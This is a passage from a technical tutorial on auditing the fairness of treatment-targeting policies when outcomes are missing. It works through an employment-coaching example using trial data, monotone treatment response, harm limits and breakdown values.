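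The two rows on prospects apply monotone treatment selection in its original and its reversed form. An auditor who assumed that the score picks out people who would struggle would use the reversed form and get the narrowest range for the gap, but the ranges for the two groups' own rates would both be wrong. In the trial, high scorers did better than low scorers both with and without coaching. The records would not reveal the auditor's mistake, which would also lead to the conclusion that coaching raises the job rate in group 1 by at least 0.40 on average, when the true figure is 0.125.

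### Adding outcomes from before the system existed

Files from before the office offered any coaching can supply part of what the current records lack. Suppose they show that 30% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 found a job within six months, and that the same would happen today without coaching. Then 70 of every 100 people in group 1 are in need. The current records show that 40 of them are low scorers, so the other 30 must be high scorers, and the need-based rate is 30/70, or 0.43. The same subtraction gives 30/65, or 0.46, for group 2. These rates match the trial's exactly, and the calculation adds only one old figure per group to the current records, without assuming MTR.

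The TPR bounds tighten much less. In group 1, the old figure implies that 20 of the 50 high scorers would have found a job without coaching, and 30 did so with it, so at least 10 of the 50 must be responders. Up to 40 low scorers might also be responders, so the TPR is at least 10/50, or 0.20. It could still be as high as 1, because coaching might help none of the low scorers. For group 2, the lower bound is 5/40, or about 0.13, and the upper bound is also 1. The TPR gap could therefore be anything from −0.80 to 0.88, and MTR would not change that. Files from before the programme cannot show how low scorers would do with coaching, because none has ever received it.

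The calculation also depends on today's job market being like the old one. If jobs have become scarcer, more people are in need than the old files suggest, and the additional people the records do not account for are all high scorers.

### Hidden reasons for treatment: the Paxlovid audit

In many systems, a person makes the final decision and considers things that are not in the records. Overlap is then less of a problem, because some people with the same recorded features get treatment and others do not, but unobserved confounding returns. For example, if doctors prescribe a drug partly because a patient looks ill, patients with and without a prescription would have had different outcomes even if nobody had been treated.

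Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use data from before the treatment was available to bound the need-based rate in this situation. They call this rate the treatment rate among the needy. They code death as Y = 1, so 1 is the bad outcome in their paper and the good outcome here.

The basic method requires only counting. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treat 50 of the 100. At worst, those 50 include all 10 patients who would survive anyway, so doctors treat only 40 of the 90. At best, all 50 would die without treatment. The need-based rate, the share of the 90 whom doctors treat, is therefore between 40/90 and 50/90, or 0.44 and 0.56, whatever the doctors' reasons are.

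Theorem 1 in the paper applies this count separately to patients with the same features x. Let r(x) be the risk of a bad outcome without treatment, estimated from the earlier period, and π(x) the share treated once the drug is available. The bounds for a group are then

Lower bound: E[max(0, π(x) + r(x) − 1)] / E[r(x)]

Upper bound: E[min(π(x), r(x))] / E[r(x)]

with averages over the group's patients in the earlier period. No outcomes from the later period are needed. The theorem does require that the risk at each x stayed the same between the periods, and that the patients in need had the same mix of features in both. Splitting patients by x often narrows the range a great deal. If 30% of all patients get treatment and 30% would die without it, the overall count allows any rate from 0 to 1. But if the features separate patients at high risk from patients at low risk, and doctors treat the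 two at different rates, many of those values drop out. For a policy that follows recorded features exactly, π(x) is always 0 or 1 and the two bounds meet, which is why the old figures settled the employment office's need-based rate.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to outpatients eligible for Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, using a US database that pools patient records from 76 centres and includes more than seven million people with confirmed infections. The bounds of Theorem 1 ran from 0 to 1, so doctors could have treated everyone who would otherwise have died, or none of them. Few outpatients would die without the drug, so r(x) is very small. The upper bound is 1 because the share treated, π(x), exceeds r(x), and the lower bound is 0 because π(x) + r(x) is below 1.

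To get further, they limited how strongly the hidden reasons could matter. Among patients with the same features, they compared those who would survive untreated with those who would die, and assumed that the probabilities of treatment in the two groups differ by a factor of at most γ. A value of 1 means no unobserved confounding, and an infinite value returns the bounds of Theorem 1. The resulting range is easy to derive. Call the treatment rate among patients in need q, and suppose the rate among the others is k times as large, with k between 1/γ and γ. The overall rate π(x) is the weighted average q · r(x) + kq · (1 − r(x)). Solving for q gives

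q = π(x) / (r(x) + k(1 − r(x)))

and setting k to γ and then to 1/γ gives the lower and upper bounds. They can be combined with the bounds from the count.

With this limit, the range for Black patients lay entirely below the range for White patients for every γ up to 1.11, and below the range for Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21. For comparison, Byun and colleagues removed diabetes from the features, which changed the predicted probability of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09 for any patient in the test data. They conclude that the disparity is real unless some unrecorded variable influenced prescribing more than diabetes did.

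The conclusion is fairly secure for the comparison between Black and Asian patients. It is less secure for Black and White patients, because 1.11 is barely above 1.09. Several hidden factors, each weaker than diabetes, could together exceed the limit. When the risk of death is very small, the range for q runs from about π(x)/γ to γπ(x). Ignoring sampling error, two groups' ranges therefore separate only if their treatment rates differ by a factor of more than γ², which is about 1.23 for γ = 1.11 and 1.46 for γ = 1.21.

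The assumption of a stable risk is also somewhat doubtful here, because Paxlovid became available in the United States in December 2021, just as Omicron was displacing an earlier, deadlier variant.

Byun and colleagues chose to audit decisions by patients' need for treatment rather than their response to it. They note that guidelines for new drugs often rely on a patient's risk because there is not yet firm evidence on who responds best. They add that bounding a rate among patients who would die without the drug and survive with it would require much stronger assumptions.

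### Limiting the difference in outcomes instead

While the parameter γ restricts how people made their decisions, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) restrict outcomes in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. For people with the same features, they bound the difference in average outcomes between those whose outcome was observed and those whose outcome was not. They argue that this restriction is often easier to judge, because a past decision may combine several people's choices. For example, whether a loan goes ahead depends on the bank's offer and the applicant's acceptance. The limits can come from a related outcome that is available for everyone, such as default on other credit, or from random assignment of cases to decision-makers.

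Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on loan applications at a large Australian bank. If one ignores unobserved confounding, a benchmark credit score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much unobserved confounding it would take for this disparity to disappear, and left readers to judge whether that much is plausible. Reporting this amount alongside the conclusion is useful in an audit, because people who disagree about how much confounding there is can still agree on the calculation.

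*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a similar limit on odds. Among people with the same features, the odds of the outcome for those whose outcomes are hidden may differ from the odds for those whose outcomes are observed by at most a factor Γ. If half of the observed group has the outcome and Γ is 2, the rate in the hidden group is between one third and two thirds. The value of Γ must come from outside the records, for example from knowledge of the field.

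Neither method could help the employment office with its audit, because both start from an observed outcome rate among people with the same features, and the office has no uncoached high scorers from whom to calculate one. Rambachan and colleagues explicitly require that, at every value x of the features, at least some minimum share of people have an observed outcome.

An audit can sometimes reach a useful verdict without assuming any limit on selection. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study decisions such as bail, where reoffending can be observed only among defendants the judge releases. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' rates of a given decision. Although the missing outcomes leave the accuracy of every possible algorithm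 uncertain, the records can sometimes prove that the current algorithm is not on the frontier, meaning that whatever the missing outcomes are, some other algorithm would do better on one of these measures and no worse on the rest. They then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of missing outcomes.

This matters for regulation because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and an accuracy figure based only on observed outcomes can mislead. A regulator could order the replacement without knowing how accurate either algorithm is. But the result does not apply directly to responders, because releasing a defendant reveals the missing label, whereas no decision reveals who is a responder.

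## Bounds from a randomised trial, without and with monotonicity

A randomised trial includes high scorers who get no coaching and low scorers who do, and the deployed system's own records contain neither. With the trial, the employment office knows the success rates with and without coaching in each of its four cells, where a cell is everyone in the same group with the same features. The only unknown left in each cell is the share of people whom coaching harms. The trial data limit how small or large that share can be, and those limits give bounds on the TPR and the TNR.

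### How many people the treatment could harm

For a single cell, let m₀ be the success rate without treatment, m₁ the success rate with it, and h the share of people harmed. Given m₀ and m₁, h determines the shares of all four response types.

| Response type | Share of the cell |
|---|---|
| Harmed person | h |
| Responder | τ + h |
| Good outcome either way | m₀ − h |
| Bad outcome either way | 1 − m₁ − h |

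The second row holds because τ is the share of responders minus the share harmed. The third holds because people who succeed without treatment are either harmed by it or succeed either way, and the fourth because people who fail with treatment are either harmed by it or fail either way.

No share can be negative, so each row gives one condition on h. Together they are

max(0, −τ) ≤ h ≤ min(m₀, 1 − m₁)

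The upper limit holds because every harmed person would succeed without treatment and fail with it, so harmed people cannot outnumber either those who would succeed without treatment or those who would fail with it. The lower limit is above zero only where treatment lowers the success rate. If the rate drops by ten percentage points, treatment must harm at least ten people in a hundred. Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, after Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding, who studied how far two probabilities restrict a joint one. The limits are sharp because every h between them gives four non-negative shares that reproduce both success rates.

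Adding τ throughout gives the limits on the share of responders, which Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, state as

max(0, τ) ≤ share of responders ≤ min(m₁, 1 − m₀)

Plecko and Bareinboim derive the limits on harm in the same way, for cells where τ is not negative, but give m₁ alone as the upper limit on responders. That limit is looser than necessary when success is common. If the success rate is 0.70 without treatment and 0.90 with it, only 30 people in 100 fail without treatment, so at most 30 can be responders, while m₁ gives a limit of 90.

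The limits are this simple because the outcome is yes or no. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) proves that, for such outcomes, the sharp bounds on individual effects equal the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, and notes that this is a special case. If the office measured earnings instead of employment, it would need a different calculation, such as the one Kallus gives for the share of people harmed.

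For the office, the limits per 100 people in each cell are as follows.

| Group | Score | Policy's decision | Harmed people | Responders |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | High | Coach | 0 to 40 | 20 to 60 |
| 1 | Low | Do not coach | 0 to 20 | 5 to 25 |
| 2 | High | Coach | 0 to 40 | 10 to 50 |
| 2 | Low | Do not coach | 0 to 30 | 10 to 40 |

### From the cells to the error rates

The TPR is the number of coached responders divided by the number of all responders. Since each cell has a share τ + h of responders, we can write both error rates in terms of h, as Kallus and Zhou do in their Proposition 3:

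TPR = E[Z · (τ + h) | A = a] / E[τ + h | A = a]

TNR = E[(1 − Z) · (1 − τ − h) | A = a] / E[1 − τ − h | A = a]

Additional responders raise the TPR if they are in a treated cell and lower it if they are in an untreated one. The TPR is therefore highest when every treated cell has the most harm the limits allow and every untreated cell has the least. It is lowest when these are reversed.

Harm to coached people raises the TPR, a measure of how well the policy targets its help, because the trial has fixed τ. If coaching harms one more person in a cell, it must also help one more, or the success rates would no longer match the trial's. Only the extra responder counts towards the TPR.

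These are the two extreme populations for group 1, per 100 people in each cell.

| Population | Score | Responders | Harmed people | Good outcome either way | Bad outcome either way |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest TPR | High (coached) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| | Low (not coached) | 5 | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Lowest TPR | High (coached) | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| | Low (not coached) | 25 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

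Both populations would have produced the trial results the office observed. In the first, the policy coaches 60 of 65 responders, a TPR of 0.92. In the second, it coaches 20 of 45, a TPR of 0.44. The same steps give TPRs of 50/60, or 0.83, and 10/50, or 0.20, for group 2.

The same populations also give the bounds on the TNR. Everyone coached is either a responder or a non-responder, so the population with the most coached responders has the fewest coached non-responders. In group 1's first population, 95 of the 135 non-responders go without coaching, which gives the highest possible TNR, 0.70. In the second, 75 of 155 do, which gives the lowest, 0.48. In group 2 the TNR lies between 60/150, or 0.40, and 90/140, or 0.64. Kallus and Zhou prove in Proposition 5 that these intervals are sharp and that the two rates reach their upper bounds together and their lower bounds together.

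Nothing in the trial ties the harm in one group to the harm in the other. The lowest possible gap is therefore group 1's lowest rate minus group 2's highest, and the highest possible gap is group 1's highest rate minus group 2's lowest:

TPR gap: 0.44 − 0.83 = −0.39 to 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72

TNR gap: 0.48 − 0.64 = −0.16 to 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The trial does not settle the sign of either gap. The policy may reach group 1's responders far more often than group 2's, or far less often. The trial still rules out the most extreme disparities, whereas the office's own records allowed a TPR gap anywhere from −1 to 1. It also shows that the policy reaches at least 44% of group 1's responders and at least 20% of group 2's, whatever coaching does to individuals.

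The ends of these ranges can be reached only in unusual populations. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that harm reaches its upper limit in a cell only if nobody there would succeed both with and without coaching, or nobody would fail both with and without it. For group 1's high scorers, both conditions would have to hold, so coaching would have to determine the outcome for every one of them. A TPR gap of 0.72 would also require that every low scorer in group 2 who would have found a job without coaching fail to find one with it. A caseworker would probably dismiss this with good reason, but based on knowledge of coaching and job-seekers rather than on the trial. An auditor who wants to use that knowledge has to state it as an assumption, either MTR or a weaker limit on harm.

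### Why features that predict outcomes narrow the bounds

The range for h in a cell has a simple width. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper leaves the smallest of four numbers, the success and failure rates in the two arms:

width = min(m₀, 1 − m₀, m₁, 1 − m₁)

If half the people in a cell succeed in each arm, the bounds have a width of 0.50, the largest possible. If 95% succeed with treatment, the width is at most 0.05, because only the few who fail with treatment could have been harmed. For the bounds to be narrow, the features need to predict the outcome well in only one arm, and they need not predict who responds. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Given a range for the correlation between the two potential outcomes, the width of their bounds on harm depends on how much the outcomes still vary among people with the same features. They therefore recommend collecting more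 features that are related to the outcome.

For a whole population, the sharp bound is the average of the sharp bounds at each feature value, as in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023). This average never gives a wider range than pooling everyone first, but it does not always give a narrower one. With the office's score, for example, both methods give the same upper limit on harm. Pooling group 1 across scores gives success rates of 0.30 and 0.425, so coaching could harm at most 30% of the group. Averaging the limits at each score, 0.40 and 0.20, also gives 0.30. In group 2, both calculations give 0.35.

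The score does not help because the untreated success rate sets the upper limit in every cell, although it ties with the treated failure rate among group 1's high scorers. A feature lowers the overall limit only if it separates people who mostly fail from people who mostly succeed, so that the untreated success rate is smaller in some cells and the treated failure rate is smaller in others.

Suppose the office also knew whether each person had worked in the past year, and that this divided group 1's high scorers into equal halves. One half finds work at a rate of 0.10 without coaching and 0.30 with it, and the other at 0.70 and 0.90. The averages are still 0.40 and 0.60, and the effect is 0.20 in both halves, so the new feature does not help the office decide whom to coach. But coaching can now harm at most 10% of each half, because only 10% of the first half would find work without coaching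 and only 10% of the second would fail to find work with it. The maximum number of responders among 100 high scorers falls from 60 to 30, and the upper bound on the group's TPR falls from 0.92 to 30/35, or 0.86.

To raise the lower bound, the feature would have to do the same for the low scorers. Suppose it identified a fifth of them with a success rate of 0.80 without coaching and 0.85 with it, leaving the rest with rates of 0.05 and 0.10. Coaching could then harm at most 15% of the fifth and 5% of the rest, or 7 in 100 low scorers instead of 20. The lower bound on the TPR would rise from 20/45, or 0.44, to 20/32, or 0.63. The policy would not have to use the new feature, since an auditor may use any feature recorded before the trial's lottery.

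How much this helps depends on how predictable the outcome is. In a simulation by Kallus, half the people in each arm succeed. When the features predict nothing, the share harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and as they become more predictive the range shrinks to the single value 0.25. Kallus also analysed a real trial of counselling for unemployed people in France, where the outcome was a job within six months. The recorded features were not very informative and narrowed the bounds only somewhat. For some changes of programme, though, they raised the lower limit on harm above zero, which matters for testing MTR. An auditor of an employment service should expect results closer to those of the French trial than to those of the simulation.

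A small average effect widens the bounds on the TPR in particular. In group 1's low-scoring cell, coaching helps 5 people in 100 if it harms nobody, and 25 in 100 if it harms as many as the data allow. In their own audit using the same French trial, Kallus and Zhou found that the bounds on the TPR were very sensitive to assumptions about harm because responders were likely to be rare. Access to the public counselling programme raised the employment rate by only 2.3 percentage points. About 2 participants in 100 were therefore responders if the programme harmed nobody, and about 4 in 100 if it harmed 2 in 100.

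### Adding monotone treatment response

MTR sets h to zero in every cell. With a trial, h is the only unknown, so MTR reduces the bounds on each rate to a single value. MTR could not narrow the TPR bounds from the system's own records because one success rate was also missing from every cell.

Kallus and Zhou prove this for the TPR in their Proposition 2. The proof has four steps, in which R denotes the event that a person is a responder.

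Bayes' rule comes first. It turns the share of responders who are treated, which nobody can observe, into the share of treated people who are responders:

P(Z = 1 | R, A = a) = P(R | Z = 1, A = a) · P(Z = 1 | A = a) / P(R | A = a)

Next, consider people in one cell. The difference between their two success rates is the share of responders minus the share harmed. Under MTR the share harmed is zero, so

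P(R | X = x, A = a) = τ(x)

The third step averages over cells. The policy decides from the features alone, so once we know a person's features, learning that the policy treats them reveals nothing more about whether they are a responder. The share of responders among treated people is then the average of τ(x) over the treated cells, and the share in the whole group is the average over all cells:

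P(R | Z = 1, A = a) = E[τ | Z = 1, A = a]

P(R | A = a) = E[τ | A = a]

Substituting both into the first line gives the result:

TPR = E[τ | Z = 1, A = a] · P(Z = 1 | A = a) / E[τ | A = a]

The numerator is the total effect among the people whom the policy treats, per member of the group, and the denominator is the total effect if it treated everyone. Under MTR, then, the TPR is the treated people's share of the group's total effect. The same argument for non-responders, who make up a share 1 − τ(x) of each cell, gives

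TNR = E[1 − τ | Z = 0, A = a] · P(Z = 0 | A = a) / E[1 − τ | A = a]

The third step fails if a caseworker overrides the system using information that is not in the features. A caseworker who is good at judging who will benefit would pick more responders from a cell than τ(x) implies, and the formula would understate the TPR.

In group 1, the average effect is 0.20 among the coached half and 0.05 among the rest, so the TPR is 0.10/0.125, or 0.80. In group 2, the TPR is 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. For the TNR, we replace each effect with one minus the effect. This gives 0.475/0.875, or 0.54, in group 1 and 0.45/0.90, or 0.50, in group 2.

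| Rate | Evidence | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPR | Own records | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| TPR | Trial | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0.20 to 0.83 | −0.39 to 0.72 |
| TPR | Trial and MTR | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TNR | Own records | 0.17 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.67 | −0.50 to 0.48 |
| TNR | Trial | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.64 | −0.16 to 0.30 |
| TNR | Trial and MTR | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

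Under monotone treatment response, the true negative rates are nearly equal, so the disparity comes almost entirely from missing people who would respond to treatment, rather than from giving places to people who do not need them or cannot benefit from them.

The trial alone leaves a range for the TPR gap that is 1.11 wide. Adding the MTR assumption reduces that range to a single value without any new data. Kallus and Zhou consider MTR defensible for interventions that provide an extra benefit or resource, but they warn that the estimates may be unreliable if the assumption fails even slightly.

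Other assumptions also produce single values, but different ones. If an analyst assumes that, within a cell, a person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, the share of responders is m₁(1 − m₀), and the TPRs are 0.64 and 0.52, a gap of 0.13 instead of 0.30. Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues say that such independence is unlikely to hold in general. In the office's case, a job-seeker with good contacts is more likely to find work both with and without coaching, and the score does not record contacts. The calculation still shows that the gap of 0.30 depends on the monotonicity assumption as well as on the trial data.

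### Does coaching that lowers nobody's chances satisfy MTR?

People usually defend MTR by arguing that the intervention cannot reduce anyone's chances. This claim is weaker than MTR if luck affects the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a population in which some people recover if and only if they get the treatment, and everyone else has the same chance of recovery with or without it.

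In group 1's high-scoring cell, this would mean that 20 people in 100 find a job only with coaching and the other 80 have an even chance whether or not the office coaches them. The success rates are then 0.40 without coaching and 0.60 with it, as in the trial, and coaching lowers nobody's chances. But if the outcomes with and without coaching are independent coin tosses for each of those 80 people, on average 20 of them would get a job only without coaching. These people count as harmed under the definition, so MTR is false. Another 20 would get a job only with coaching and count as responders.

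If we build all four cells this way, the TPR is 0.66 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.14. An auditor who relies on MTR must therefore believe not only that coaching is harmless in the everyday sense, but also that anyone who found work by luck without coaching would have found it with coaching too. Dawid reasonably doubts that there is any fact about this. All of these populations stay within the trial's bounds, however, because the bounds allow any relationship between the outcomes with and without coaching.

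### What the formula measures if MTR fails

Whether or not MTR holds, we can still calculate the right-hand side of the TPR formula. It consists only of average effects, which the trial identifies, and it has a meaning of its own. The denominator is the net number of good outcomes that treating the whole group would add, with responders counted as gains and harmed people as losses. The numerator is the net number that the policy adds. Their ratio is the share of the group's net gain that the policy captures:

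share of net gain = E[Z · τ | A = a] / E[τ | A = a]

Coaching everyone in group 1 would add 12.5 jobs per 100 members, and the policy adds 10, or 80% of that gain. In group 2, coaching everyone would add 10 jobs per 100 members, and the policy adds 5, or 50%. These shares don't depend on how many people coaching harms. An auditor can report them as findings of the trial, provided the auditor calls them shares of net gain and not true positive rates.

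Plecko and Bareinboim's proof that their rule for scarce places is optimal depends on the same fact. A policy affects the number of good outcomes only through the sum of τ over the people it treats, whatever mixture of responders and harmed people produces τ. Kallus and Zhou note in *Assessing Disparate Impact of Personalized Interventions*, the conference version of their paper, that the terms in the formula are ordinary average treatment effects for subgroups, so any standard method for such effects can estimate them. The measure should also be acceptable to someone who rejects joint counterfactuals, because its definition doesn't involve two outcomes of the same person.

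The share of net gain does not answer the question about responders, though, because one harmed person cancels one responder. By leaving out group 2's low scorers, the office forgoes a net 10 jobs per 100 people, whether those 100 include 10 responders and nobody who would be harmed, or 40 responders and 30 who would be harmed. Kallus and Zhou discuss several views of who has a claim to the intervention, one of which is that everyone who stands to gain has one. On that view, the net number of jobs lost does not determine how many people with a claim were left out.

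Limited places also affect the comparison with treating everyone, because the office can coach only half of each group. If it chooses using only the score, no other half would capture more than 80% of the net gain in group 1 or more than 50% in group 2. The 30-point difference therefore comes from the score, not from bad use of it.

Unlike a TPR, the share of net gain can exceed 1. If a programme adds 10 jobs per 100 people in the half of a group it treats and would lose 2 jobs per 100 in the other half, the share is 10/8, or 125%, because treating everyone would add fewer jobs than treating only the first half. A negative τ in any cell also contradicts MTR, so the auditor could not read the share as a TPR in that case. If gains and losses nearly cancel across the group, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. It is then better to report the numerator alone,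 as jobs added per 100 members, which for the office is 10 in group 1 and 5 in group 2.

The TNR formula has no comparably natural reading. Without MTR, 1 − τ equals the share of non-responders plus the share of harmed people, who are already non-responders, so the formula counts each harmed person twice. The values of 0.54 and 0.50 are then shares of a weighted total that would not interest an agency. Without MTR, an auditor should therefore report the TNR only as a range.

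## Allowing for a limited amount of harm

With the trial, the office can put the TPR gap at 0.30 if coaching harms nobody, or anywhere from −0.39 to 0.72 if it may harm as many people as the data allow. Kallus and Zhou cover the cases in between by assuming that treatment harms at most a share B of people with the same group and features. Setting B, the harm allowance, to 0 gives MTR, and setting it to 1 imposes no limit.

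### The bounds for a given allowance

The calculation is the same as for the trial alone, with a lower ceiling on harm. In each cell the ceiling is now

c(x) = min(B, m₀(x), 1 − m₁(x))

For each group, let p_T and p_U be the shares whom the policy treats and leaves untreated. Let τ_T = E[Z · τ | A = a] and τ_U = E[(1 − Z) · τ | A = a] be the net gain from treating each of these two parts, per member of the group, and let c_T and c_U be the same two averages with c in place of τ. In this notation, the bounds in Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 5 are

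Highest TPR: (τ_T + c_T) / (τ_T + c_T + τ_U)

Lowest TPR: τ_T / (τ_T + τ_U + c_U)

Highest TNR: (p_U − τ_U) / (1 − τ_T − τ_U − c_T)

Lowest TNR: (p_U − τ_U − c_U) / (1 − τ_T − τ_U − c_U)

As with the trial alone, all the permitted harm is among treated people in the upper bounds and among untreated people in the lower bounds. With B = 0.05 in group 1, τ_T is 0.10, τ_U is 0.025, and c_T and c_U are both 0.025. The TPR is then between 0.67 (0.10/0.15) and 0.83 (0.125/0.15). In group 2 it is between 0.40 and 0.60.

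To bound the gap, we again subtract one group's upper bound from the other's lower bound, and vice versa. These bounds are sharp because B limits each cell separately, so harm in group 1 doesn't affect how much harm is allowed in group 2. If the auditor instead assumed that coaching harms at most 5% of job-seekers across both groups, the groups would share one limit. Subtracting the separate bounds would then give a range that is correct but possibly too wide.

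| Harm allowance B | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (MTR) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.67 | −0.10 to 0.52 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| 0.40 or more | 0.44 to 0.92 | 0.20 to 0.83 | −0.39 to 0.72 | −0.16 to 0.30 |

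Beyond 0.40 the allowance has no effect, because the success rates already rule out more harm than that in every cell.

Researchers in other fields relax monotonicity in similar ways. In studies that randomly encourage people to take a treatment, the counterpart of a harmed person is a "defier", who does the opposite of what the encouragement suggests. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) derives sharp bounds for such studies when defiers make up at most a stated share of the population.

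### Cells where treatment lowers the success rate

The formulas allow the harmed share of any cell to be as low as zero. This is wrong wherever τ(x) is negative, because treatment must then harm at least a share −τ(x) of the cell, and ignoring this lower limit can produce impossible results. Kallus included the limit in his later work.

In the earlier example, a programme adds 10 jobs per 100 people in the half of a group it treats and would lose 2 per 100 in the other half. With B = 0.05, the formula gives a highest TPR of 0.15/0.13, or 1.15, but a TPR cannot exceed 1. The formula assumes that treatment would harm no one in the untreated half, which would mean −2 responders per 100 there. At least 2 per 100 would have to be harmed. If exactly 2 are, that half has no responders and the TPR reaches its highest possible value, 1.

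The correction replaces τ(x) with max(τ(x), 0) before averaging, wherever τ_T or τ_U appears without the matching c_T or c_U. The order matters because a positive average can include cells with negative effects. If the treated half consists of two equally sized cells with effects of 0.30 and −0.10, its average effect is 0.10, but at least 15% of its members are responders.

A negative effect also rules out small values of the allowance B. In the example of the programme that would lose 2 jobs per 100, the trial refutes any B below 0.02, including zero, which is MTR. An auditor who used a smaller B would be calculating bounds for a population that is inconsistent with the trial. So the first step is to find the lowest τ(x) and, if it is negative, to consider only values of B of at least −τ(x). All four of the office's effects are positive, so its B can start at zero.

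### How much harm would overturn the finding

Choosing B in advance is difficult, but an auditor can avoid it by working backwards from the conclusion. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) describe fixing a conclusion and looking for the weakest assumptions that support it. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) defines the breakdown value as the smallest relaxation at which the conclusion fails. In an audit, this is the smallest harm allowance at which a conclusion about the gap fails.

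Suppose the office's conclusion is that its policy reaches a larger share of group 1's responders than of group 2's. It holds as long as group 1's lowest TPR is above group 2's highest. Up to B = 0.20, the success rates do not limit harm any further than B does, so the two bounds meet where

0.20 / (0.25 + B) = (0.10 + B) / (0.20 + B)

Multiplying out gives B² + 0.15B − 0.015 = 0, whose positive solution is about 0.069. With this value of B, the TPR could be 0.63 in both groups.

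The office could report it like this: "If coaching harms nobody, the policy reaches 80% of responders in group 1 and 50% in group 2. Group 1's rate is higher unless coaching keeps about 7% or more of the people in some group and score band from finding a job they would have found without it." Above the breakdown value, group 1's rate may still be higher, but the trial and the allowance no longer prove it.

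A stronger conclusion breaks down at a lower B. The claim that the gap is at least 0.10 holds only up to B = 0.042. The TNR gap is just 0.04 under MTR but stays positive up to B = 0.076, because harm changes the number of non-responders by a much smaller proportion than the number of responders. A small disparity can therefore have a high breakdown value, so the auditor should report both the size of the disparity and its breakdown value.

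Is 7% a lot? The average effect of coaching is 0.125 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2, so the breakdown value is 55% of one and 69% of the other. But those are averages over whole groups, while overturning the finding requires harm in two particular cells, group 1's low scorers and group 2's high scorers:

| At the breakdown value, per 100 people | Group 1, low scorers | Group 2, high scorers |
|---|---:|---:|
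| Net gain in jobs (τ) | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Harmed people | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Responders | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| People who would find a job without coaching | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Share of those people whom coaching harms | 34% | 17% |

The last row is the most informative. Among people in group 1 who would have found a job by themselves, coaching would have to stop a third of the low scorers from finding one, but none of the high scorers. In group 2 the pattern would have to be reversed. A caseworker can judge whether that is plausible more easily than she can judge an abstract 7%. Occasional clashes between coaching sessions and interviews seem unlikely to cause so much harm, or to cause it in such an odd pattern.

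How harm is distributed across cells matters as much as the total amount. *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) assumes in its main sensitivity analysis that the vaccine harms the same known share of people at every value of the features, then varies that share. If coaching harmed the same share of every cell, group 2's TPR would stay at 0.50 and group 1's would stay above it, whatever the share. An auditor who used this method would conclude that no amount of harm could reverse the gap, which would be misleading because the auditor has no more reason to believe that harm is equal across cells than that it is zero.

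The allowance can also differ between groups, which turns the breakdown value into a curve that Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. If coaching harms nobody in group 2, the office's conclusion holds until coaching harms 15% of group 1's low scorers. If it harms nobody in group 1, the limit is 30% of group 2's high scorers. The frontier runs between these two points and passes through the point where the allowance is 0.069 for both groups. An auditor who has reason to expect more harm in one group can read off how little harm the conclusion then allows in the other.

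Masten and Poirier drew their own frontiers in a study of how having been a child soldier in northern Uganda affected wages, which asked how many people benefited. The frontiers relax both the assumption that people became soldiers effectively at random and the assumption that they would have the same rank in the wage distribution whether or not they had been soldiers. Some of the stronger conclusions were fairly robust to failures of the second assumption but not necessarily of the first. An agency that relies on ordinary records instead of a trial could draw a similar frontier, with the harm allowance on one axis and the strength of unobserved confounding on the other.

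### Statements about several rates at once

Under MTR, the office's disparity comes mostly from missed responders, because the TPR gap is much larger than the TNR gap. We cannot confirm this from the separate ranges at B = 0.05, because the TPR gap could be as small as 0.067 and the TNR gap as large as 0.073.

However, no single population produces both of those values. The smallest TPR gap requires harm among group 1's low scorers and group 2's high scorers and none elsewhere, while the largest TNR gap requires the opposite. Within any one population, the TPR gap exceeds the TNR gap by at least 0.05.

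Kallus and Zhou give a general method for questions like this. The auditor assigns a weight to each group's TPR and TNR and finds the highest weighted sum that the data and the allowance permit. Here the weights on TPR and TNR are 1 and −1 for group 1, and −1 and 1 for group 2. Repeating this with the signs of all the weights reversed finds the lowest sum. The function that takes the weights and returns the highest sum is called the support function. Molinari describes its wider use in partial identification, where it can represent any convex set of possible values.

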